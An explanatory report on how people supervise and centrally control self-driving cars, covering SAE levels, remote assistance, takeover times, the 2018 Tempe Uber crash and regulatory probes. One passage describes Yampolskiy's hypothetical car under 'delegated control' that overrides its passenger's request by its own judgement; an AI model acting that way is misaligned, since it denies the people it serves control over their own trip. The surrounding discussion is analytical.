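# Human supervision and central fleet control of self-driving cars

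## What it means to supervise or to command a self-driving car

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose hardware and software do some or all of the driving. People oversee these cars in two main ways. Under human supervision, a person in the car or at a desk elsewhere watches the automation, or waits for its requests, and can intervene. Under central control, software and staff outside the cars issue orders that many cars must follow at once, such as to keep out of a flooded district. The two overlap because control centres usually have human staff.

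### The driving task and the levels

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an association of engineers and technical experts. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known in the industry as J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), a technically equivalent edition, also contains the definitions behind the levels. The basic one is the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of operating a car in traffic. It includes steering, accelerating, braking, watching the surroundings, recognising and responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling with lights or horn. It excludes choosing destinations, waypoints and departure times, so someone who only sends a car across town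 is not driving it under these definitions.

At Level 2 the automation both steers and controls speed, but it recognises and responds to only some of what happens on the road. A driver does the rest and has to supervise the whole time. At Level 3 the automation performs the entire driving task under certain conditions, so the person behind the wheel can look away but must take over when the car issues a request to intervene. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. At Level 4 nobody has to take over, because the automation itself brings the car to a stop if a part fails or the car reaches the edge of the conditions its designers planned for. Level 5 automation does the same but is not restricted to particular conditions. The term automated driving system (ADS) covers only the hardware and software of Levels 3 to 5, which can do the whole driving task.

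The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds and times of day, in which the designers built the system to work. In one of ISO/SAE's examples, a Level 4 car's domain is an area of a city centre marked off on a map. When a failure affects its driving, the car turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help. The stable, stopped state it reaches is called the minimal risk condition.

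Despite the term "minimal risk", a stopped car can still pose an unacceptable risk, as Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*. In earlier work, several of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car that lost its radio link on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how fast the following vehicle reacted, and judged this fallback unsafe under their assumptions.

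Two features of the scheme often trip people up. A level belongs to whichever automation feature is switched on at the moment, so one car can be at Level 2 on one stretch of road and Level 4 in a car park. And the levels describe the role the design gives to each party, whatever the party actually does. A driver who plays with a phone while a Level 2 feature steers is still the driver. (Both "self-driving" and "control" are on ISO/SAE's list of deprecated terms, but everyone goes on using them.)

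Carmakers are pulling back from Level 3, the middle of the three levels. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes Level 3 systems that cost €6,000 to €7,000 and, until recently, worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. BMW is dropping its system from this year's revision of the 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from two models. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) takes Waymo's robotaxis, which carry no driver, as the current example of Level 4. In practice, the main options are therefore a car whose driver must watch constantly and a car with no driver.

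Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, found gaps between what J3016 covers and what drivers, manufacturers and policymakers need from it, but concluded that a clearly better taxonomy would be hard to write. The gap relevant to this report is that J3016's levels specify who drives and who responds when something fails, but not how much power an outside party has over the car. Two Level 4 fleets can differ greatly in that power.

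### Three questions about authority

To understand any authority over a car, it helps to ask who holds it, how many cars it covers, and what it lets the holder do.

A person or a piece of software may supervise or command one self-driving car, a few or an entire fleet. Both mistakes and benefits grow with the number of cars. "Control" covers at least four powers. Advising means supplying information that the car's software takes into account along with its other inputs. Permitting means releasing a car that would otherwise wait. Vetoing means stopping or forbidding something. Commanding means deciding what the car does, leaving its software no choice.

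The line between advice and command has caused the most argument when the person is far from the car. J3016 separates remote assistance, in which a distant person gives information or advice while the ADS keeps driving, from remote driving, in which that person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) propose a test based on the stages of driving software, which senses the surroundings, plans a path, and then acts on the steering, throttle and brakes. Under their test, the distant person is assisting if their input enters at the sensing or planning stage and driving if it goes directly to the acting stage.

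An operator's equipment does not determine whether they are driving the car or advising it. If the car cannot classify a dark patch on the road, an operator might turn a steering wheel as if to go round it. The software may use that movement only as evidence that the patch is a real obstacle, and then plan its own path. By Shi and colleagues' test, the operator has then given advice. They also describe a separate class of remote intervention, which includes releasing a car to start its trip, ordering a safe stop and switching the ADS off. These powers let a person permit or veto the car's operation without steering it.

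The table classifies six roles by these questions. The safety monitor sits in a test car and watches a prototype ADS. SAE's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) uses the term "in-vehicle fallback test driver" for this role. An automated intersection manager is software that assigns approaching cars their turns to cross a junction.

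| Role | Who holds the authority | How many cars | What the holder may do | Who does the driving task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 driver | A person in the car | One | Veto and command | The driver, with the automation's help |
| Safety monitor | A person in the car | One | Veto, then command after taking over | The ADS, until the monitor takes over |
| Remote assistant | A person elsewhere | Usually one at a time, many in a shift | Advise and permit | The ADS |
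| Remote driver | A person elsewhere | One at a time | Command | The remote driver |
| Fleet operations centre | Staff and software | Up to the whole fleet | Permit and veto trips; command where cars go | The ADS |
| Automated intersection manager | Software | Every equipped car near one junction | Permit or refuse entry | The ADS |

The entry for remote assistants is the contested one. Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University for more than 25 years, argues in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that much of what companies present as advice amounts to making life-and-death driving decisions. He would judge the role by whether the assistant's decision can hurt someone, even if the assistant has no steering wheel. In his view, "advise" in the table correctly describes the software architecture but misrepresents the assistant's responsibility.

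### One car at a dark signal

Suppose a car reaches a busy junction where a power cut has put out the traffic lights, as happened across a large part of San Francisco in December 2025. In California, a dark signal counts as a stop sign for every direction, so each driver stops and then crosses in turn. The rule is simple, but it is harder to notice that a signal is dark and to take turns with people who may have forgotten the rule.

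When a traffic signal is dead, the driver of a Level 2 car has to see the junction, brake, and work out whose turn it is. The automation keeps the lane and the distance to any car ahead, but if there is none, it may well carry on at speed. It need not warn the driver, since it may be unable to recognise a dead signal.

A safety monitor sits in the same seat but is testing an ADS that should handle the junction without help. The monitor therefore lets it try, and judges from second to second whether it has begun to slow early enough. TRL's *Remote operation of CAVs Project Endeavour Main Report* describes the safety driver's work as continually monitoring both the surroundings and the car's digital displays. If the monitor steps in too soon, the engineers learn little about their system, but if the monitor waits too long, the car is already among the crossing traffic.

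A robotaxi without a human driver stops at the line and sends a request to a remote assistant, who looks at the camera images, sees that the signal lamps are out, and either reports this to the car or approves the crossing that the ADS has proposed. The ADS still picks the gap and drives, but it relies on the assistant's account of the signal, which can be wrong. Koopman reports that in January 2024 a Waymo robotaxi went through a red light after an incorrect command from a remote operator. A moped rider who had the green light fell and slid, apparently in reaction to the robotaxi. No injuries were reported.

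A remote driver could drive across the junction without having to explain it to the software, but would depend on the radio link. Brettin and colleagues work through the equivalent case of a construction site. The ADS hands over control because the site lies outside its operational design domain, and the connection then degrades when the car is halfway through. The remote driver can no longer control the car properly, and the ADS is not designed to drive there.

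The staff of a fleet operations centre may never look at this junction. They see an outage map, or many similar requests from one district, and order every car to avoid the area. That is a decision about where to travel, so it lies outside the driving task. It helps cars that are still two kilometres away a great deal but does little for the one already at the stop line.

With an automated intersection manager, cars with the right equipment would not need traffic lights. Each car would request a time slot and cross when it got one. Pedestrians and older cars would get no slots, and if a power cut disabled both the lights and the manager, a robotaxi would need some other rule for crossing.

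Whoever has authority over the car sees less of this junction, and more of all the others, the further they are from the car. Neither view replaces the other, because the driver in the first case doesn't know that forty more signals are out, and the fleet centre has no information about the cyclist who is about to cross.

### "Please stop the car!"

Suppose the fleet centre skips the rerouting and orders every car in the district to stop. What should the robotaxi do if it is halfway across the junction?

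In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) imagines a person in a smart self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!" and describes four ways the car might respond. Under explicit control, it stops immediately, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. Under aligned control, it infers that the person probably needs a toilet and stops at the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at a gym because a workout would be good for the person.

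Of the four, only explicit control takes the order literally and leaves the car stationary in fast traffic. Obeying the order is unsafe here, even though the car has no defect and the speaker means no harm, because the speaker left out "when it is safe to", as people do. If the same order goes to a fleet, cars that obey it literally stop wherever they receive it, some of them in junctions and some across the exits of fire stations.

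A self-driving car should carry out some orders literally, because under implicit control it relies on its own perception to find "the first safe opportunity" to stop, and people sometimes order a stop because that perception has gone wrong. Koopman describes a case in San Francisco in which a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian, misdiagnosed the crash, and began pulling over with the person trapped underneath. A car following a stop order under implicit control would also pull over, but an immediate stop would have been much better here. Designers have to decide which orders the car carries out literally and who may give them.

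Yampolskiy argues that people who keep control will sometimes give contradictory or malevolent orders, while people who hand control to a machine no longer have it, so neither choice provides both control and safety. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) makes a milder version of the first claim, that control does not suffice for safety because people often make unsafe choices themselves. This milder claim applies readily to cars, but the claim that handing control to a machine means losing it applies less well. Yampolskiy is writing about the worst case, a superintelligence that improves itself, and he grants that people can fully control a simple enough program, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe. A robotaxi is far from either. More importantly, its designers can split the authority over a single manoeuvre between a person and the machine.

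Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has provided for Level 4 cars with a "technical supervisor", who corresponds to a remote assistant. As Shi and colleagues explain, when such a car cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, it goes to a minimal risk condition and notifies the supervisor. The supervisor may approve a manoeuvre the car has proposed or suggest another. The car must then check the manoeuvre and may refuse it if it would put someone at risk. At a traffic light that is out, for example, the car would proceed only if the supervisor gave permission and the car's own check found the manoeuvre safe. This guards against a careless supervisor and against a car that would break a rule on its own judgement. It does not help when both make the same mistake, for example because they rely on the same dirty camera.

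### Why have either, and why not both

The best argument for having one person watch one car, preferably from inside it, is that the person does not depend on the automation to detect its own errors. Koopman's first concern about remote assistance is that the car must recognise when to call for help, and the Cruise car did not wait for an answer before it moved. Someone in the driver's seat can act without a call or a radio link, and can deal with situations the designers did not anticipate. A mistake by that person also misdirects only one car. These advantages all depend on the person paying attention, which is a lot to assume.

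One argument for central authority is that a central system can collect information from across the fleet and the city, and act on it for every car within minutes. A car or driver can't see from the road that the power is out three districts away, or that another car of the same model braked for no reason this morning. Central control also needs far fewer people than there are cars, which is much of the commercial appeal of a robotaxi. The danger is that a wrong order can also reach every car within minutes.

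A self-driving car can be both supervised by a human and under central control. The first description specifies who holds the authority, and the second how many cars that authority covers. Both fit an operations centre with staff at the desks. A car can also be subject to several authorities at once. For example, the robotaxi at the dark signal could be under a fleet order to leave the district while it waits for a remote assistant's answer about the lamps. It could also carry an on-board safety check, a simple monitor that blocks any action that would break set safety limits, whoever ordered it.

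The designers have to decide whether the fleet centre, the assistant or the on-board check takes precedence when they conflict. For example, the fleet centre may have ordered the car to clear the junction and the assistant may have told it to wait, just as the on-board check detects a cyclist.

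## The human in the car who must watch and take over

A person in the driver's seat can normally switch the automation off at once by braking or turning the wheel, without waiting for anyone to settle which order takes precedence. This can protect people only if the driver acts in time, and decades of research give reason to doubt that they will.

### From the hazard to the brake pedal

Suppose a Level 2 car is travelling along a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and a lorry has stopped in its lane. The driver must first notice the danger, by seeing the lorry or hearing an alert. The driver must then work out how far away the lorry is, whether the next lane is free, and how close the car behind is. Next, the driver chooses between braking and changing lanes, moves their hands and feet to the controls, and finally brakes or steers.

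At 30 metres per second, the car travels 75 metres during a 2.5-second takeover and 210 metres during a 7-second one. It then needs roughly another 50 metres to stop, even with full braking on a dry road.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants to examine how long people take to take over. The time was measured from the stimulus, either an alert or the hazard itself, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies' 520 average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. At motorway speed, a car travels 82 metres in 2.72 seconds and almost 600 metres in 19.79 seconds.

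The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers who have time use it, for instance to check the mirrors or shift in their seat, so slow drivers don't explain most of this spread. In urgent situations, mostly those with a collision no more than 8 seconds away, drivers took over in 2.25 seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish how fast drivers can take over from how fast they think they need to. They found no consistent effect of age.

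Holding a phone or tablet delayed drivers' takeover by an average of 1.33 seconds, or 40 metres at motorway speed. Looking at a screen without holding it added only 0.29 seconds. In a separate experiment, some of the same researchers found that drivers took longer to move their arms from the other task to the controls than to perceive and understand the alert. Practice made drivers one second faster the second time they took over than the first.

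These averages probably make drivers look quicker to take over than they are. The calculations left out drivers who never responded, only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and participants in an experiment usually expect something to happen. The slowest responses, such as those of drivers who have fallen asleep, cause the crashes, and an average reveals little about them. A fast takeover can also be a bad one, since some studies found that drivers with little time braked or steered violently.

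For these reasons Zhang and colleagues decline to name a safe amount of warning. They cite two earlier reviews that did give figures. According to one, anything under 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to the other, 10 seconds is adequate. Even 7 seconds' warning can require more range than a car's sensors have. The long-range radar on the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 reached 180 metres, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). At 30 metres per second, a radar with that range can give at most 6 seconds' warning of a stationary lorry.

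### Why the person is often not ready

A driver who only has to watch may lose vigilance. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) drew on mid-twentieth-century experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. A long motorway drive with working automation is close to that situation. The driver may still be facing forward but no longer taking much in.

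Overtrust is different because it involves a decision, even if a half-conscious one. A driver who has seen the automation work many times concludes that it doesn't need watching, and picks up the phone. Better automation strengthens this conclusion. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. It found overreliance among the probable causes of two earlier crashes with Level 2 cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

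A falling error rate is not enough evidence that a supervised car is getting safer, because the driver may also become less attentive. The number of dangerous errors that nobody corrects is the number the automation makes multiplied by the share the driver misses. In a hypothetical example, a car makes ten such errors in 100,000 km and an alert driver misses 5% of them, so half an error goes uncorrected on average. If an improved car makes one error over the same distance but its driver misses 50%, the average is still half an error, and the tenfold improvement in the automation has not made the road safer. Real drivers may lose more or less attention than this.

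Drivers can start to overtrust a system before their first drive. Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to the US vehicle safety regulator that Tesla had promoted its supervised system with misleading safety statistics, and that such claims "may shape how drivers use" it. This is a politician's argument, not a measurement, but it is plausible because the product is called Full Self-Driving.

Mode confusion occurs when a driver is wrong about which functions are switched on. A single trip can include several modes with different demands on the driver. In the Uber test car, Volvo's automatic emergency braking worked while a person drove but switched off whenever Uber's automated driving system was driving. An operator who assumed that emergency braking was always on would have been wrong in the mode where it was needed. Mode confusion is hard to count in crash data because a car's logs record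 which mode was active, not which one the driver believed was active.

The last problem is loss of skill. Bainbridge notes that physical skills deteriorate without use, above all the fine judgement of how strongly to act and when. An out-of-practice operator overcorrects, then has to wait to find out whether the original fault or the correction caused the result. In a car this would mean braking too hard or steering too far. It is less clear how much skill ordinary drivers lose over years with Level 2 automation, since most still drive by hand part of the time. Drivers who learn in such cars will have developed less skill in the first place.

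### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, but the paper has become the standard argument against using a person as the backup for a machine. Bainbridge argued that designers regard the operator as unreliable and so automate as much as they can, leaving the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks include handling the rarest and hardest situations, which require more skill than usual. The operator has to take over after something has already gone wrong, using skills that the automation has allowed to decay.

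The operator also has to check the automation between emergencies, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". She argues that if the company installed a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, no person can verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the same judgement the company thought inadequate.

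Operators get almost no practice when a system rarely needs their help, so the most successful automation may need the most expensive training.

The claim about checking applies less well to cars than the other claims do. A plant operator sees the process only through instruments and may arrive up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for it. A driver can look through the windscreen and form a usable picture in seconds. Drivers also know what good driving looks like, and they can see that the car is about to hit somebody without following the computer's reasoning.

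The driver can't see whether the automation is about to brake. At 60 metres from a pedestrian, a car that will brake late looks the same from the driver's seat as one that won't brake at all. Waiting to find out uses up the distance the driver needs to stop, but a driver who never waits might as well be driving the car themselves. Some version of Bainbridge's impossible task therefore remains, though it is caused by a lack of time rather than by the machine's superior judgement.

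Bainbridge proposed that the machine should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap, and that operators should control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that isn't possible, practise on a simulator. Many driving emergencies develop within a few seconds, and for failures that fast, Bainbridge held that only a reliable automatic response will do. If designers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the system.

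(Thirty years later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, went back to the argument with case studies from three other fields that depend on technology, to see where the ironies persist.)

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing an automated driving system in modified Volvo XC90s in Tempe, Arizona, with one operator in the driver's seat of each car. At 9:58 p.m., one of these cars was travelling at about 72 km/h when a woman began to push a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the car hit and killed her. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

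| Seconds before impact | The automated driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | No detection yet | Looks down to where her phone lies |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, about 107 m ahead; the system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "other" and "vehicle"; no predicted path crosses the car's | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, at first static and then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
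| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

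Two design decisions explain most of the middle column. Whenever the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber's training for operators did cover jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they saw them routinely.

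The one-second delay was deliberate too. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so the software waited to check the hazard or give the operator time to take over. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system was not designed to apply it just to reduce the impact. Emergency braking then depended on the operator, but the car did not alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact. That was too late for anyone to take over, so the arrangement could work only if she noticed the danger without an alert.

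The NTSB concluded that the operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact if she had been watching the road. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and full braking within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped it short of the pedestrian. That is a little faster than the 2.25-second average for urgent takeovers, but most of the people in that average had not been watching the road with their hands near the wheel. An attentive operator would have had a fair chance of stopping in time and a better chance of at least slowing the car substantially before impact.

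This operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no such activity. Arizona prosecutors later charged her.

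Her case doesn't fit the half-hour limit on vigilance well, because the streaming began before the car reached a public road. It looks more like overtrust that had built up over earlier shifts, as she had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. She could evidently still respond when alerted, because about 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later.

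The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause, and Uber's weak risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes. Uber gave both jobs to one person after it installed a tablet that made note-taking easier, and this change also let it run more cars. The second person could also have spotted hazards and presumably made the operator less likely to watch television.

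Uber also filmed every operator, but managers seldom watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. They retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's videos before the crash. Since such infrequent checks found 18 violators, other operators were probably also using their phones undetected.

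### What drivers do in ordinary cars

The Tempe crash may be unrepresentative because it involved an experimental system and an employee who broke the rules. Two studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, used ordinary volunteers driving cars on general sale.

In the first, researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology filmed 29 people who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist keeps the lane and the distance to the car ahead. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, compared three groups that drove versions with different software. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, participants were much more likely to check their phones, eat or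 do something else with their eyes and hands while using the system than while driving unassisted. Some grew more distracted as they got used to it. One group was distracted for more than 30% of the time with the system on, from the first fortnight to the last. (The Tempe operator's figure was 34%, though the two studies counted different things.)

The groups had only about ten volunteers each, and Reagan could not say whether the software explained the differences between them. People also choose when to switch automation on, probably on easier roads where they would be less careful anyway. However, these volunteers knew that a camera was filming them, which should have made them more careful if it changed their behaviour at all.

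An earlier IIHS field study, described in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, offers a clue to the cause. Volunteers who used only adaptive cruise control, which handles speed but not steering, were no more likely to take both hands off the wheel than when they drove manually, though some looked at or picked up their phones more. Volunteers using Pilot Assist were more likely to take both hands off than when driving manually. Having to steer seems to keep drivers' hands on the wheel, where they need to be for a fast takeover.

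In the second new study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month. The researchers counted how often the car issued an attention reminder and how often it escalated to stronger warnings or slowed down. Many drivers soon learned the interval between reminders. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel, and mostly prevented any escalation (Malay Mail, 2024). The drivers had learned to do something else while supervising the car and to interrupt it when reminded, so their high compliance overstates how well the safeguard worked.

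Bainbridge described the same thing in control rooms, where managers tried to keep operators attentive by making them write a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

US regulators have examined both the driver's attention and the car's warnings in supervised driving. In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found that Tesla's driver-assist features did too little to keep drivers engaged (The Verge Today, *Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving linked to hundreds of crashes*). That October the agency opened an inquiry into how Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system despite its name, handles fog, sun glare and other conditions that reduce visibility. In March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes as a required step before the agency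 can seek a recall.

The NHTSA (2026) document that opened the investigation covers an estimated 3.2 million cars and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. It defines the problem as the system failing to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver. According to Strong's *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving-Related Crashes*, officials want to know whether the warning gives drivers enough time to respond. An open investigation is not a finding of a defect, and a crash rate can't be calculated without knowing how many kilometres the cars drove. A separate NHTSA inquiry, mentioned in CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*, concerns cars that ran red lights with the system in use.

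The visibility inquiry matters here because a system whose camera can't see through glare may also fail to detect the problem. The driver then gets no alert and has to notice the problem unprompted, as the Tempe operator had to. A distracted driver may well be relying on an alert.

### Can better safeguards repair it?

Carmakers and testing companies can reply that these problems come from bad safeguards, which cameras, escalating alerts, lockouts and proper training would fix. Measurements support parts of that reply.

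Alerts shorten takeovers. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled, drivers who received a takeover request responded 0.58 seconds sooner than those who did not. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a request by sound or vibration than to a purely visual one, though only a handful of studies made that comparison. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels about 42 metres in that time. But an alert doesn't help if the car fails to issue it, or issues it with only 0.2 seconds left.

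Cameras that track the driver's gaze address a different weakness, because the driver can't pass their check by nudging the wheel. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed one that sounds a chime when the operator has looked away for several seconds and sends the video to a supervisor. The crash timeline allows a rough estimate of how such a camera might have helped. The operator began looking down for the last time 6 seconds before impact. A chime after 3 seconds would have left her 3 seconds, about the time she had needed for her earlier takeover and perhaps enough to brake hard. A chime after 5 seconds would have come as she was looking up anyway. The camera would have been more useful 23 minutes earlier, when she looked at the phone for 26.5 seconds. That would have set off the chime and sent a report to her supervisor while she was still on the first lap.

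In the takeover data, drivers were slower to take over when they were looking away from the road and, above all, when they were holding something. A camera can detect both. A driver can also face the road while thinking about something else, but tasks that occupied only the mind or the ears had no significant effect on the average takeover time. These data don't measure how well drivers responded once they took over. Experiments have linked high mental workload to fast but dangerous responses, which a gaze camera will not prevent.

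There is little evidence on how much driver-monitoring cameras improve takeovers on real roads. The IIHS studies don't settle the question, because the safeguard their Tesla drivers learned to satisfy checked the steering wheel. The studies also don't show what good equipment could achieve. Motor1's *IIHS: Drivers 'More Likely To Multitask' When Using Advanced Driving Assists* reports that IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems and found nearly all of them poor. It would be unfair to call driver monitoring a failure because of poor examples, but carmakers can hardly claim the benefits of good monitoring for cars that lack it.

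A lockout disables the automation for a while after the driver has ignored several warnings. This gives drivers a reason to respond, but only in the way the car measures. Drivers who nudge the wheel within three seconds never trigger a lockout. Combined with a good camera, a lockout would take automation away from the people who misuse it most. They would then be driving by hand, possibly with the phone still in their lap, and it is unclear whether that makes them safer.

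Training seems the most likely remedy to work, at least in the short term, since a single earlier takeover made drivers a full second faster. But Uber's operators had at least three weeks of training, which included a closed course, motorised dummies representing jaywalkers, and instructions to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. The operator in the Tempe crash had even received a reward for her overall performance. One crash can't show that training fails in general, and trained operators did sometimes intervene. One swerved away from an oncoming car and hit a parked one. Still, the Tempe crash suggests that training teaches people what to do but has much less effect on whether they are still doing it on the seventy-fourth lap.

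When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it relied less on any single operator's character. It put two people in each car again, limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours a shift, down from 10, and required a break after 2 hours. These changes are a sensible response to what is known about vigilance, but they are affordable only for a small test fleet, because carmakers cannot put a second adult in every customer's car.

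After the Tempe crash, Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Volvo's engineers had simulated 20 variations of the crash, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. With the standard system on, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. Uber had disabled the system partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and partly because the brakes had no rule for prioritising commands from two computers. Engineers solved both problems after the crash. Of all the changes, this one comes closest to Bainbridge's advice about failures that develop in seconds, and it lets the car brake without relying on the person.

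Uber's simplest change was to lower its top test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph when it resumed testing, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters. During an average takeover of 2.72 seconds, a car travels 55 metres at 45 mph and 30 metres at 25 mph.

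## Remote assistants who answer a car's questions

A driver or safety monitor has to notice trouble unprompted for hours at a time, whereas a remote assistant responds to a request that the car's software sends when it flags something as uncertain, then moves on to the next car. This removes most of the vigilance problem, but it also means that an assistant can correct only the possible errors that the software flags.

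Much of what outsiders know about the job comes from replies to 14 questions that Senator Edward Markey sent to seven American companies on 3 February 2026. Aurora runs driverless lorries, and the other six (May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) run or test passenger services. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) likens the company's specialists to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. In its letter, Waymo rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because they follow a flight from start to finish, while a Waymo assistant deals with a car for a few seconds and then returns to a general pool.

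### From the request to the answer

Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, explains the process with an example in which roadworks narrow two lanes to one and several of the cones have been knocked over. The software can't tell with enough confidence which lane is open, so the car slows or stops and sends its sensor data to an assistant. The assistant replies that the right lane is closed and the left lane is open. The software then compares this answer with the sensor data. If the left lane is visible and clear, the car proceeds. If something doesn't match, the car can send another request or stay where it is.

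Companies differ in when their cars ask remote assistants for help. May Mobility's cars ask before a manoeuvre outside their pre-approved driving behaviour. Motional's cars ask in unusual situations, such as odd traffic controls at a pickup point. Waymo's cars ask whenever more context might help, even if the software could confidently continue alone.

Waymo's system sends each request to an assistant the company has certified for that type of task. The simplest tasks include checking whether a car is empty or clean, and harder ones include suggesting a path around an obstacle. A separate, more senior group, the Event Response Team, handles collisions, police and towing.

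Zoox's assistants can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see the software's planned next move. Motional's assistants receive data from the exterior cameras and sensors but nothing from the cabin. A person in the driver's seat would still have more information. Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, points out that a remote person may be unable to tell where a sound comes from, can't feel bumps, and may have poor video at night.

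The assistant's answer can range from a single word to a drawn route. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) cites a classification with four types: correcting what the software perceives, planning a path together with it, setting waypoints, and setting a whole trajectory for the car to follow. Motional's process is an example of joint planning. The car sends a proposed plan with its request, and the assistant either approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pickup area.

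The software still does the driving, whatever the assistant answers. Waymo's letter cites a video in which an assistant suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter it, and moves only once the road is clear. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", and that in the vast majority of cases the software resolves the question itself before the answer arrives.

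A car doesn't always get an answer. Aurora's safety requirements assume this will happen, and its lorry should then do something safe without help, such as pulling off the freeway. If the assistants can't get a Motional car moving, it stays where it is until someone drives out to it.

### When the remote person drives instead

With remote driving, the software doesn't have to send a question or check a human's response. Hans and Walter argue that this makes remote driving more capable than remote assistance. Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving. They say an assistant can help only after the car has stopped, which may hold up traffic. A remote driver can take over a moving car and keep driving for miles where the lane markings have disappeared. They concede that remote driving's main weakness is that it needs a fast and stable connection throughout.

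Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that its staff may drive cars remotely in service. Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. The operator can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits the car to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has built a tool that lets a trained employee prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, but has used the tool only in training.

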